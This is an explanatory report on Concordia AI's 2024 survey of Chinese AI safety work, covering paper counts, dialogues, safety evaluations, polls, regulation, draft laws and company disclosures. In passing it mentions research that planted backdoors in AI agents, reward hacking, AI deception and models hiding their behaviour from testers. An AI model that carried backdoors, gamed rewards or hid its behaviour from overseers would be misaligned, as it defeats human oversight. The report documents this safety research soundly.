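# Concordia AI's work on AI safety in China in 2024

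## Concordia AI and the scope of its 2024 work

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety, the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. It documents, largely for readers abroad, what Chinese scientists, companies and officials are doing about the risks of AI, and it also takes part in this work as an adviser, organiser and trainer. Its main publication of 2024 was the second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, a survey of the field. It also ran a newsletter, a website of translated expert writings and several public databases.

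Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and is its chief executive. Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). In a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse described then having a policy affiliation with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, and later advising OpenAI, around 2019, on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. After returning to Beijing, Tse helped the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory, write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. Tse founded Concordia AI at about that time.

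Tse wrote the 2024 survey with two colleagues, senior research manager Jason Zhou and senior program manager Kwan Yee Ng. According to Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*, Ng handles the organisation's dealings with the United Nations, the AI safety summits and unofficial international dialogues. Ng also helped write the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

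Concordia AI divides its work into three areas. The first is advising on AI safety and governance in China, by sitting on expert committees and writing policy papers, such as a co-written report on how to release the code and weights of large models responsibly. The second is building up the technical field. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, in June 2023 it co-hosted a full day of talks at the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference, with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the leading Chinese universities. It also ran what it describes as the first fellowship in China on safety and alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour accord with human values. The third area is international cooperation, and the survey belongs mostly there.

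### From the 2023 report to the Spring 2024 update

The first edition was much longer, at about 160 pages. Concordia AI released it on 23 October 2023, nine days before the British government opened its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Concordia AI knew of no earlier attempt to map the whole field in China, and thought foreigners understood little of what Chinese actors thought or did about AI risk. On Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Ng recalled that after the launch of ChatGPT, some influential people had framed AI as a zero-sum contest between China and Western countries, and had argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them.

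The 2023 report found that China had strong regulatory tools, which its regulators could apply to the most serious risks but had not. It also found that at least thirteen notable laboratories had published relevant research within a year, and that there was too little polling to draw many conclusions about public opinion. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, Tse attended the Bletchley summit and shared the report with other participants. Staff later briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Google DeepMind, the Tony Blair Institute, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading American developers set up. That is a good list for a small organisation, but it comes from Concordia AI itself, and a briefing is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

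Zhou, Ng and Tse published the Spring 2024 update on 14 May 2024, the day Chinese and American officials were due in Geneva for the first meeting of their governments' dialogue on AI. They changed the format to a deck of 107 slides. A typical slide has a headline claim and a few bullet points of evidence, and the underlying lists of papers, policy documents and dialogues are in online databases. Most of the content covers the months since October 2023.

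The deck covers six subjects: technical research (27 slides), domestic governance (18), international governance (15), companies and industry bodies (10), expert views (9) and public opinion (2). Public opinion gets only two slides because the authors found just one new relevant poll. The slide format suits a briefing better than an argument. A headline about "growing convergence of views" among major powers needs more support than three or four bullets can give, so a sceptical reader has to go to the linked documents and judge for themselves whether the evidence supports the claim.

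### What counts as frontier AI

Zhou, Ng and Tse limit the survey to risks from "frontier AI", a term they take from the Bletchley summit. They classify AI systems by how general they are and how much harm they could do, and include two groups in the survey.

One group is highly capable general-purpose models, defined as those at or above about the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama 2. This excludes the older GPT-3. The threshold was low by world standards even in 2024, but one set at the level of the best American models would have left few Chinese systems to survey. *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), an article in the Shanghai-based English-language magazine Sixth Tone, cited a Chinese evaluator's finding that the country's top models, including Baidu's Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, had by then passed GPT-3.5.

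The other group is narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as some models for bioengineering. This group's boundary is less clear, because the paper gives examples but no test. It classes AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a low-risk narrow system, along with the Go-playing AlphaGo, but it counts an unnamed bioengineering model as dangerous. Someone repeating the exercise could therefore put a new biological model in either group.

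### One Chinese term for safety and security

The Chinese term for the survey's subject is 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*). The first four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the last two, *anquan*, cover both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI uses "AI safety" to mean protecting people from broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and "AI security" to mean protecting the systems themselves from attack. A Chinese official who calls for more *anquan* may mean either or both. When the context is unclear, Zhou, Ng and Tse write "AI safety/security". ChinAI, the newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI, uses the same slash.

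Official translators have also had to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets domestic priorities about every five years, and called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. The official English translation uses "safety". Concordia AI's review of the year, *AI Safety in China* (2025), notes that translations of some earlier documents used "security". The change may reflect a shift in emphasis, but the Chinese word stayed the same, and officials act on the Chinese text.

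Much of what Chinese regulators do under the heading of *anquan* is content security, which means keeping a model's output within the rules on permitted content. This does not fit easily into either of Concordia AI's two definitions, because a chatbot that discusses a banned political subject has not had an accident or been attacked. Ding told Sixth Tone that it is sometimes unclear which meaning applies in a policy document. Ding thought the overlap could still be useful, because a tool such as China's registry of algorithms, introduced for other purposes in 2022, might later help to regulate more advanced systems.

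China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is much more critical. It supports dialogue on catastrophic risks, but argues that the Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI and that key parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This disagreement affects how to count Chinese "safety" activity. Ding would see a standard that mostly tests for forbidden content as a foundation for later work on frontier risks, while China Media Project would see it as a tool of political control with a reassuring name, and it could be both. The Spring 2024 report mostly addresses this by specifying how much of each document concerns content and how much concerns frontier risk, which is more useful than the translation alone.

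### What the survey leaves out

Zhou, Ng and Tse define safety and security separately and exclude most of security from their scope. A single subject can therefore be only partly covered. Using a frontier model to carry out a cyberattack is in scope because it is misuse, but breaking into a developer's servers to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is out of scope because it is an attack on an AI system.

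The Spring report covers misuse of AI models but excludes theft of their weights, even though a thief with the weights can remove a model's safeguards and then misuse it. In December 2024, Concordia AI co-hosted a workshop on safety testing, and the summary it later published described protecting models against theft and interference as an important and neglected measure. The Spring report contains almost no information on how well Chinese developers do this.

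The survey also excludes lethal autonomous weapons, with the brief explanation that it focuses on non-military risks. This keeps the survey to a manageable size and probably makes it easier for a Beijing organisation to discuss with foreign governments. The drawback is that the clearest result of the Chinese and American talks in 2024 concerned a military matter, the November agreement on keeping nuclear weapons under human control, which the year-end review had to cover anyway.

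### The rest of the year

The survey was one item in a busy calendar:

- All year: Concordia AI published its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, which it had started in 2023 and aimed to send out every two weeks. It had more than 700 subscribers by May.
- May: Tse spoke at the AI Seoul Summit, the successor to Bletchley, where Concordia AI was one of ten invited organisations from academia and civil society. Tse asked governments to agree on red lines, meaning risks that no country should tolerate, to test for early signs of them, and to settle in advance how to respond.
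- 5 July: Concordia AI hosted a forum on frontier AI safety and governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
- October: Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, presented the survey's findings on policy in a short talk.
- 3 December: Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed-door workshop in Singapore on testing, with more than 20 specialists from more than six countries.
- Early 2025: Concordia AI published its review of 2024, which updated five of the survey's six subjects and dropped public opinion.

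### Funding, seats and independence

Near the end of the deck, Zhou, Ng and Tse give one slide to conflicts of interest. They write that Concordia AI is independent and is not affiliated with or funded by any government or political group. They disclose that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and say that none of this business related to the report. They do not give the amounts or name the clients, so readers of their chapter on corporate practice cannot tell whether a company it discusses has paid Concordia AI for advice.

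The organisation also takes part in the system it describes, as deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA). The alliance is an industry association with close ties to the state. Four government departments directed its founding in 2017, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, helps to lead it. CAICT entrusted the alliance with setting up the committee in September 2023, partly to bring industry's views into policy. The statement about funding can therefore be accurate but incomplete, since an organisation can take no government money and still have a regular working role in a body that government departments oversee.

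This gives Concordia AI access that a foreign think tank would struggle to get. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* reports that its senior governance lead, Fang Liang, attended the alliance's plenary meeting in March 2024 and spoke at a meeting of the committee. At the time, Concordia AI and CAICT were working through the committee to collect examples of good frontier safety practice from Chinese companies and universities. The access had clear limits, though, because two months later the Spring report still described companies' internal ethics and governance practices as largely "a black box".

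Concordia AI often assesses people and bodies it works with. Zhou, Ng and Tse rate the AIIA committee as the part of the alliance most active on frontier safety, but mention their organisation's seat on it only 28 slides later. They report on alignment research by Yang Yaodong of Peking University and on public warnings by two senior scientists, Gao Wen and Zhu Songchun. Tse, Ng and a colleague had co-written a long survey of alignment research with all three the previous autumn. They also feature a paper on attacking language models through computer code that two alumni of Concordia AI's fellowship co-wrote. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, and none of it shows that a judgement is wrong. But Concordia AI also has an interest that a list of clients would not reveal: its purpose includes international cooperation, so it has a stake in finding that China is a willing partner.

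There is decent evidence that these ties have not distorted the report. In it, Concordia AI also writes that the alliance's safety benchmark deals mainly with content and data security, that DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model lacks concrete safety measures, and that Ant Group's claim about how many of its staff work on ethics is hard to verify. Such criticisms are awkward to publish about peers and possible customers. Much of the report also rests on public papers and documents that others can check. If the ties do distort anything, they more likely affect which developments get a slide and how hopeful the headline is.

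The ties have since grown closer. By 2025 Tse described direct work with leading laboratories and companies on their safety frameworks as one of the organisation's three pillars. That year Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab wrote a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* identifies Shanghai AI Lab as a key state-backed laboratory, and the lab's research appears throughout the Spring 2024 report. Tse also now advises the World AI Conference on governance, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, and gives expert advice on AI to a national think tank that belongs to the China Association for Science and Technology.

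## Counts of research, dialogues and safety tests, and the opinion polls

Concordia AI put technical research first among the findings of its Spring 2024 report, and its main evidence on research is a count of papers. It collected papers and preprints on frontier AI safety that came out between April 2023 and May 2024 and had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. An average of 6 a month appeared for seven months, then nearly 15 a month for the next six, or roughly 130 in total. One label on the report's chart of research topics is 0.7%, which would be a single paper out of 134 to 153, so the true total is probably a little above 130.

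### What went into the count

Concordia AI sorted the papers into categories that it adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher:

- Alignment was the largest category. Three of its papers dealt with "unlearning", which means making a trained model lose particular knowledge or behaviour.
- Robustness is a model's ability to withstand outside interference. Researchers from Peking University and WeChat AI, for example, planted backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) in AI agents that shop online or use software tools, with substantial success.
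- Systemic safety covers wider risks such as cyberattacks, deepfakes and scientific misuse. Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China built a test of how easily people could misuse AI in chemistry.
- Monitoring includes tests for dangerous capabilities and also interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model.

The rise from 42 papers to 90 is far too large to be due to chance. Whether it reflects growing interest in safety is less clear.

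Concordia AI counted only papers that studied frontier models. It chose this rule to get a clearly defined dataset, and acknowledges that the rule excludes many safety papers on smaller models. The rule affects interpretability research most, because much of it uses small models. This partly explains the report's finding that Chinese interpretability work is "relatively lacking".

The rule could also inflate the growth. A professor might have studied attacks on small image classifiers in early 2023 and switched to chatbots that autumn, as many people in the field did after ChatGPT. Only the later papers would count, although the professor was no more interested in safety than before.

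The count also does not show what share of Chinese research on large language models is about safety. It rose from 6 papers a month to 15, a factor of 2.5. If Chinese research on large language models as a whole grew by the same factor over those months, the share devoted to safety did not change.

There is some evidence about the wider field, though none of it fills the gap exactly. In a July 2024 talk summarised by the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, Wu Shizhong, a former head of China's state secrets administration, reported on an analysis of preprints. Wu said that safety research lagged well behind research on new AI technology but had become increasingly popular since ChatGPT. This suggests some growth in interest, but the summary gives no numbers.

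Other sources suggest that Chinese AI research as a whole was growing quickly. Digital Watch's *Report shows China outpacing the US and EU in AI research* cites a study by Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research-data company Digital Science, which found that China's AI research output had overtaken that of the US, the EU and the UK combined. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026), an article about an index of AI papers, reports that research in mainland China is the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covers a wider range. If Chinese researchers tend to choose popular topics, some of them will have started working on language-model safety because language models were popular.

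### The key research groups

To find out which groups were doing the work, Concordia AI took the last two or three names on each paper. These "anchor authors" are usually the senior people who guided the research. Concordia AI listed a group if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more papers.

Eleven groups qualified, against 13 on the October 2023 list. Concordia AI removed five for having too few relevant publications and merged two at Tsinghua University, because the same professor, Huang Minlie, led the relevant work at both. It added four: ByteDance's Responsible AI team, Tsinghua's natural language processing lab, an AI security lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a computer vision lab at Peking University. Concordia AI attributes the fall to "a much higher bar for inclusion", so the lower count does not mean that the field shrank.

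The rule favours labs with one dominant professor. A lab where three professors had each guided two papers would miss the list despite having six papers. "Chinese" is also a loose label, since the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States, and Microsoft Research Asia, also on the list, belongs to an American company. This makes little difference to a count of papers, but it matters to a foreign government that wants to know whom to talk to in Beijing.

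To judge quality, Concordia AI then checked whether each group's anchor authors had won, or been nominated for, a best-paper award at one of nine leading machine learning conferences, and whether they appeared on a Stanford list of the most-cited 2% of scientists in their subfield. Six groups had someone with an award or nomination, and seven had someone on the citation list. Eight of the 11 groups had at least one of the two, and five had both. Concordia AI concluded that the groups' future safety research was likely to be of high quality.

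That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The citation data stopped at the end of 2022, before any paper in the database came out, so the ranking includes no citations of the safety work. The awards covered whole careers, and the researchers reported them themselves. The method also covers only senior authors, who have had the most time to collect honours, and includes no comparison with similar labs that do no safety work. Concordia AI calls the measures "incomplete and lagging" and rightly encourages readers to judge the papers for themselves. The honours do show that established scientists were willing to put their names to research in this young field.

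### From 11 groups to 24

Concordia AI extended the database to mid-December 2024 and reported about 7 papers a month in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. The number of key groups rose from 11 in May to 24. Most of the new groups were at universities, but the number of private company labs also rose, from two to five. Interpretability was still a small category, though its share had grown.

The two sets of averages suggest that the monthly number of papers jumped in the winter of 2023–24 and grew little after that. Seven papers a month from April to December 2023 makes about 63. About 42 of those had appeared by the end of October, which leaves around 10 a month for November and December. For the Spring report's six-month average to reach nearly 15, the first four months of 2024 must have produced about 17 a month, almost the same as the average for the whole year. Concordia AI also noticed the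 plateau and suggested that interest might have levelled off.

This makes the doubling of groups look odd. Concordia AI suggested that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus, even though total output was steady. A simpler explanation is that researchers had longer to reach the same threshold of three papers. The May list drew on about 13 months of papers. The year-end review sets no time limit on the three papers, so if Concordia AI counted across the whole database, researchers had about 20 months.

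Under hypothetical assumptions about publication rates, the longer window explains roughly a third to two thirds of the increase. If each group had one senior researcher who guided two safety papers a year, at random intervals, the chance of reaching three papers would be about 37% after 13 months and 66% after 20 and a half. The longer window would then raise the count from 11 groups to about 20, even if nobody worked faster. At three papers a year, the chance would rise from 63% to 89%, and the count from 11 to about 15. Anyone with the database could determine the window's actual effect by counting only the groups that reached three papers within the latest 13 months.

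### The later editions

Concordia AI continued its counts. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports figures from the July 2026 edition of the survey, including one for June 2025, the month before the period that edition covers.

| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–October 2023 | 6 | 13, under a looser rule | Concordia AI |
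| November 2023–April 2024 | nearly 15 | 11 | Concordia AI |
| 2024 | 18 | 24 in December | Concordia AI |
| June 2025 | around 36 | no figure | EconoTimes |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 in the July 2026 edition | EconoTimes |

The last two rows are single months, which can be unusually busy or quiet, so they are not strictly comparable with the averages above them. Still, they clearly show that the plateau of 2024 did not last. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), the show notes to a podcast episode, puts output at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, which is consistent with this trend.

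Concordia AI's own figure for 2023 was about seven papers a month, so the rise to 57 is about eightfold. The same notes describe it as more than tenfold, but their starting point of "a couple of papers a month in 2023" is too low. The podcast's host estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. That range is too wide to support much of a comparison, since China would already be level at the bottom of it.

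The number of groups has barely changed since 2024, while output has roughly tripled. If Concordia AI had kept both the three-paper minimum and the April 2023 start date, the list would almost certainly be much longer than 28. It has probably tightened the rule again. If so, the group counts from different editions do not form a trend.

Universities still dominate, with 20 of the 28 groups. Shanghai AI Lab co-wrote about one paper in ten. EconoTimes cites an essay by the writer Nick Corvino, who argues that China has little philanthropic money for AI safety and few established full-time jobs for independent researchers. A paper count cannot test this because it doesn't measure funding or jobs. But the dominance of universities fits Cognitive Revolution's observation that China has no equivalent of the American network of AI safety nonprofits, and that professors do the work instead.

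### Dialogues with Western countries

Concordia AI also built a database of unofficial talks between China and Western countries. It covers Track 1.5 dialogues, which mix officials with outside experts, and Track 2 dialogues, which involve only non-officials. Eight of these dialogues had focused on AI since 2022, but only two on frontier AI safety and governance. One was the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists.

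For comparison, the report mentions that China and the United States alone have at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects. The eight AI dialogues include some with other Western countries, so they can't be read as a fifth of those 40. The database counts a series as one dialogue however often it meets, so IDAIS, which had met twice by May 2024, counts once. Participants often keep such talks quiet, so the true number could well be higher.

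The more useful finding is that most participants were experts in foreign policy or the military, with fewer academic scientists, company representatives or specialists in neighbouring fields such as biosecurity. A government or foundation could act on that. Two organisations soon took steps to address the biosecurity gap, though there is no sign that the database prompted them. In April 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, launched a forum on AI and biology, and another organisation, INHR, added biology to its AI dialogues. Concordia AI describes these as the first talks between China and the West on how AI affects biological security.

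### Safety tests

In the second half of 2024, Concordia AI turned to safety evaluations, which test whether a model is dangerous or badly behaved. By the end of the year, it had recorded more than 40 Chinese evaluations in a database and found at least three government-backed research institutions that published tests of frontier risks.

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an independent review of public sources from the same autumn, has similar findings. It looked for Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Three of those it recommends to foreign partners run testing platforms: Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of AI and the think tank CAICT.

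The tests cover very different things. CAICT's platform checks for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", as well as signs that a model is hostile to humans or demands rights for itself. SALAD-Bench, from Shanghai AI Lab, has more than 200 questions on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical harm. Another of the lab's tests, FLAMES, covers ordinary harmlessness along with Chinese values such as harmony. The figure of 40 shows that Chinese institutions can build safety tests, and that some have built tests for severe risks, but not how many of the 40 are mainly about content.

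Even when a safety test exists, developers may not use it. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a study by the American research firm SemiAnalysis, which checked 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that matched the specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

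Companies may have tested more models privately, and counting releases gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model. Counting companies gives a more favorable result, with five out of ten publishing safety evaluations, according to Cognitive Revolution. Even so, the supply of Chinese safety tests far exceeds the public evidence that companies run them.

CAICT has one way to narrow it. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that the think tank invited Chinese companies to register models for testing in June and July 2026, and would then issue certificates and publicise the results. But a company that expects a bad score can stay away, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that firms take part in CAICT's tests largely because a good score helps them sell.

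Concordia AI used to list other people's tests and has since begun running its own. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes its monitoring platform, which began in 2025 with models from 15 developers around the world and covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The version online in mid-2026 compared 47 models and also covered manipulation. Cognitive Revolution draws on the platform to argue that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but that much of the gap between Chinese and American models disappears when those two companies are excluded. Concordia AI advises Chinese developers, so its willingness to publish scores that put them behind is a reason to trust the platform.

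### Public opinion

The Spring report's evidence on public opinion is much weaker, as Concordia AI acknowledges. It reviewed polls by other organisations and found that none had a fully representative sample, and that those about frontier AI were the least representative. With that caveat, it concluded that the Chinese public still seemed to think that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and that frontier AI could cause human extinction but the risks were controllable.

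The only new poll came from The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-backed news outlet, in early March 2024. In it, 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. More than two thirds of the respondents were under 35, so the sample was far younger than the Chinese population.

How much this matters depends on how differently the age groups answered. The hypothetical example in the table below assumes that 70% of the sample and 30% of Chinese adults are under 35, and that the age groups' answers differ by 20 percentage points. The figures for each age group are invented to match The Paper's 63% for the whole sample.

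| Hypothetical case | Under 35 who agree | 35 and over who agree | Result in the sample | Result after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people worry more | 69% | 49% | 63% | 55% |
| Older people worry more | 57% | 77% | 63% | 71% |

On these assumptions, each ten points of difference between the age groups changes the result by four points. Overall agreement would fall below half only if agreement were more than 32 points lower among older people than among the young. That generation gap is possible but would be very large, so adjusting for age alone probably would not overturn the majority. Adjusting for other imbalances might, because people who answer a news outlet's poll may also differ from the public in education, income or interest in technology.

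The question itself has problems that reweighting cannot fix. It left "loss of control" unclear, so respondents could have had in mind anything from a rogue superintelligence to a flood of fake videos. Respondents also did not have to weigh the dangers against the benefits, so someone who agreed with the statement may still want AI to develop as fast as possible.

Later in 2024, the reading list in *AI Safety in China* included a survey by Nick Corvino and Boshen Li of how students at top Chinese universities felt about the risks of AI. These students may well go on to build or regulate AI systems, which makes their views interesting, but they are even less typical of the Chinese public than The Paper's respondents.

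## What policy and company documents showed

Concordia AI had firmer evidence on government policy than on public opinion because it could read the official texts. The Spring 2024 report covers diplomacy and domestic rules in separate chapters. In foreign policy, Concordia AI saw "a growing convergence of views on AI safety among major powers" since early 2023. In domestic policy, however, it found leaders promoting both faster AI development and stronger safety or security, "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues".

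### Agreement abroad

Four developments supported the claim of convergence:

- In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which calls for more research on frontier AI safety. Wu Zhaohui, then vice minister of science and technology, told the summit that AI must stay under human control.
- In March 2024, China was among more than 120 co-sponsors of the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States had introduced. Four sections deal with development and unequal access to technology. Another covers safety testing, outside reports of misuse and the sharing of information about risks.
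- On 6 May 2024, China and France issued a joint statement that praised the Bletchley Declaration. China also offered to attend France's 2025 AI summit and help prepare it.
- China and the United States were about to open their AI talks in Geneva. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, had said that the talks would cover the risks of advanced AI.

None of the three texts is binding, and their language is general. Concordia AI describes the UN resolution as the minimum on which all countries agree. That description is about right, so the resolution is weak evidence of what any one government would do.

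China and Western governments may also have disagreed about where to negotiate. In March 2024 Wu spoke about AI governance to foreign experts and business leaders at a forum in China. Wu cited the UN resolution and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but apparently not the Bletchley Declaration. Concordia AI suggested this might reflect a general Chinese preference for the UN. China could share Western concerns about AI and still not want a British-led series of summits to set the rules.

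Two later events are consistent with the report's interpretation. In July 2024 the United States co-sponsored a Chinese UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. China also took part in the French summit, as pledged in the joint statement, and leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association there, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

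### Development first at home

Domestic documents from the same months gave safety much less space. The government's annual work report for 2024 introduced an "AI+" initiative to spread AI applications through the economy, but did not mention large models. Premier Li Qiang and the head of China's economic planning agency each visited AI laboratories. In the public material on those visits, Concordia AI found only a brief reference to safety, on a slide that the Beijing Academy of AI showed Li.

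The science minister, Yin Hejun, was more ambivalent in an essay. He called AI the "new focus of global great power competition" and wrote that "development is the greatest security", but also asked for equal emphasis on development and governance. Li and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, did call for human control of AI that winter, Li at the World Economic Forum in Davos and Wang in an interview during China's main annual political gathering. Both were discussing international governance, so their remarks are better evidence of China's diplomatic position than of its domestic priorities.

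The local governments of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong similarly issued policies to speed up work on large models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities across many tasks. The policies also included some measures on testing, ethics or alignment. Concordia AI thought these measures might foreshadow national rules, because China often tries out policies locally first.

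### The generative AI security standard

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, produced the most concrete safety document of the period. Its security requirements for generative AI, finalised in February 2024, set out how developers should carry out the assessments that a 2023 regulation requires for public chatbots and image generators.

Most of the requirements concern content. A developer must check at least 4,000 samples from its training data, and at least 96% of them must comply with the rules.

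A random sample of that size detects common problems well. If 5% of a corpus broke the rules, the sample would contain about 200 failures and the corpus would almost certainly not pass. But the sample could easily miss a rare and very dangerous item. If one document in 10,000 explained how to make a nerve agent, the sample would have only about a one-in-three chance of including such a document, and an otherwise clean corpus would pass either way.

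TC260 also listed "long-term" risks, including deception, self-replication and the use of AI in cyberattacks or in making biological and chemical weapons, but set no concrete measures against them. It removed the mention of these risks from a later draft, as Concordia AI noted in a footnote to its review of the year. The review also corrected the Spring report, which had called the document China's first national standard on generative AI security. It was a technical document that TC260 was still turning into a national standard.

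### Two expert drafts of an AI law

China's government announced plans for a national AI law in June 2023, and two groups of scholars wrote their own versions. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, led one group, which published a first draft in August 2023 and a second in April 2024. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who sat on the UN's AI advisory body, led the other, which published a 96-article draft in March 2024. Officials from the legislature and several ministries later attended a meeting about Zhang's draft.

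Concordia AI compared Zhang's draft with the first CASS draft and found that Zhang's put fewer burdens on developers. CASS proposed a new government agency for AI and a "negative list" of risky AI applications that would need a regulator's approval in advance. Zhang's group proposed neither, but its draft would make developers register "critical AI systems" with the government and test them every year. Unlike the CASS draft, it excluded free, open-source models from the law altogether.

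Zhang's draft still had provisions on frontier risks. Developers of AGI would have to align it with human values and report regular safety reviews to the government. The "critical" systems included foundation models, the large general models on which developers build applications, above a "certain" scale. The group did not specify the scale, and depending on the threshold, the provision might cover much of the industry or nobody. The exclusion for open source could matter even more, because the draft would apparently have exempted free models like Shanghai AI Lab's openly released InternLM2, however large they were.

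### The alignment grants

In December 2023 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, invited proposals for what Concordia AI describes as the foundation's first projects on value alignment. The call offered 3 million RMB (about $400,000) for six research directions. Two of them were a strategy for aligning large models with human values and safety, and automated evaluation, including tests of safety and security. If the foundation divided the money equally, these two would together receive about 1 million RMB (less than $150,000), enough for a small academic project. The call therefore matters mainly as a sign that a state funder considered alignment a proper subject for research.

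A separate funding call in March 2024 had 11 directions, one of which covered safety or security. Its topics were mostly older ones, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Concordia AI's figures for the call are inconsistent. The Spring report gives a total of 20 million RMB, but Concordia AI had earlier described 25 projects at 800,000 RMB each, which already come to 20 million, plus six "key" projects at 3 million each, so the call would total 38 million. Either total is far larger than that of the alignment call.

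### What companies published

To judge corporate practice, Concordia AI read the technical papers that developers had released with three new models or model families:

- **InternLM2.** Shanghai AI Lab described a new version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The lab wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers intended. It did not explain how it had measured success, and mostly tested the model's performance.
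- **ChatGLM.** Zhipu AI concentrated on making its models follow users' intentions. It defined safety in terms of harmful, toxic or controversial content. Its chief scientist, Tang Jie, spoke of work on "superalignment", keeping very advanced AI aligned with human values, but the company had published no research on it.
- **DeepSeek-V2.** DeepSeek named alignment with human values as its ultimate objective, but reported no results on any safety benchmark.

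None of the three papers described tests for frontier risks, such as help with weapons or loss of control, though the companies may have run tests that they did not publish. Some Chinese developers knew about such tests. In April 2024, Baidu's security team published an article that discussed how testers had probed GPT-4 for biological misuse. Alibaba and Tencent had also recently published reports that discussed frontier safety at some length. Those reports show awareness of the risks, but they are weaker evidence of any change in how the companies build their models.

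Ant Group made the boldest claim about resources. In December 2023 its senior vice president, Ni Xingjun, said that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models worked on "ethics construction". Outsiders could not check the figure, and the phrase could cover anything from alignment research to filtering forbidden content. Concordia AI found partial support in an international standard on security testing for language models, whose lead authors all worked at Ant. This shows that Ant had people working on security, but it does not confirm the 20% figure.

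### The content-control objection

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still object, similar to China Media Project's criticism, that much of China's "safety" policy is really control of speech.

Much in the Spring report supports the objection. Concordia AI acknowledges that the TC260 requirements mostly concern content, and that industry bodies focus on content and data security. It expected the Cyber Security Association of China, which the internet regulator oversees, to work mainly on content and cybersecurity. It also quotes the minister of state security describing generative AI as a tool for "cognitive and public opinion warfare".

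Concordia AI replies that the rules impose real costs that developers in most other countries do not face, and let regulators practise with tools they could later use on frontier AI. The registration system is the best example. At least 117 generative AI products had registered by March 2024, and 302 by the end of the year. As Concordia AI later explained, before releasing a model, a developer must test it against a bank of questions, give regulators access, and then get approval from both the provincial and national internet regulators.

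This reply is persuasive about legal powers, because a government that can already inspect a model and delay its release would not need to build a system for doing so from nothing. Some content tests also overlap with frontier risks. The AI Industry Alliance's benchmark, for example, includes questions about hazardous chemicals, because helping someone make them would break the law.

The reply is weaker on the tests. A question bank tests a chatbot's answers, but regulators worried about loss of control would need to know what a model does when it has tools, hours to work and a reason to hide its behaviour. Registration also applies only to services offered to the public, so a developer could run a dangerous model internally without registering it. TC260 could have extended its requirements to frontier risks, but it deleted the reference to them. In January 2025, though, the committee listed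 possible new standards on loss of control and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Regulators could adapt their existing tools, but they had barely started to do so in 2024.

### Policy after May 2024

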